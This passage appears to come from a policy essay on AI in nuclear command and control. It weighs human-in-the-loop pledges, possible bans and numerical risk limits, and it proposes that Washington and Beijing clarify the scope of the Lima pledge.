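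None of the four broader texts needs to be a ban on AI in NC3, so they could leave room for useful automation. A careless ban would forbid the filter on infrared tracks, which is probably the most helpful use on offer, and ORF doubts that India, with two nuclear-armed neighbours, can safely adopt rigid doctrine. The extended standard would mainly hinder prompt launch, which governments would dispute as a matter of nuclear strategy even if the software did not exist.

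Saltini and Pan argue that promises to keep a human in the loop give false assurance by fostering the belief that states have dealt with the risk. In their view, keeping machines from seizing control does little to prevent the likelier danger, that a person orders an unintended launch on bad information. They cite no evidence that anyone has become less vigilant because of a pledge, but officials have certainly overstated what the pledges cover. A numerical limit could mislead in the same way, because "one in ten million" sounds like a measurement even when half of the figures behind it are guesses.

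The risk that the narrow pledge gives false assurance is a better reason to add to it than to abandon it. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) likewise calls for agreements that turn the broad principle into "operational safeguards". Washington and Beijing could start by adding a sentence to the Lima text saying that it does not settle how either country uses AI in warning, planning or systems shared with conventional forces. The sentence would reveal no secrets and restrict nothing, but both governments would probably still be reluctant to publish it because it would show how limited their promise is.
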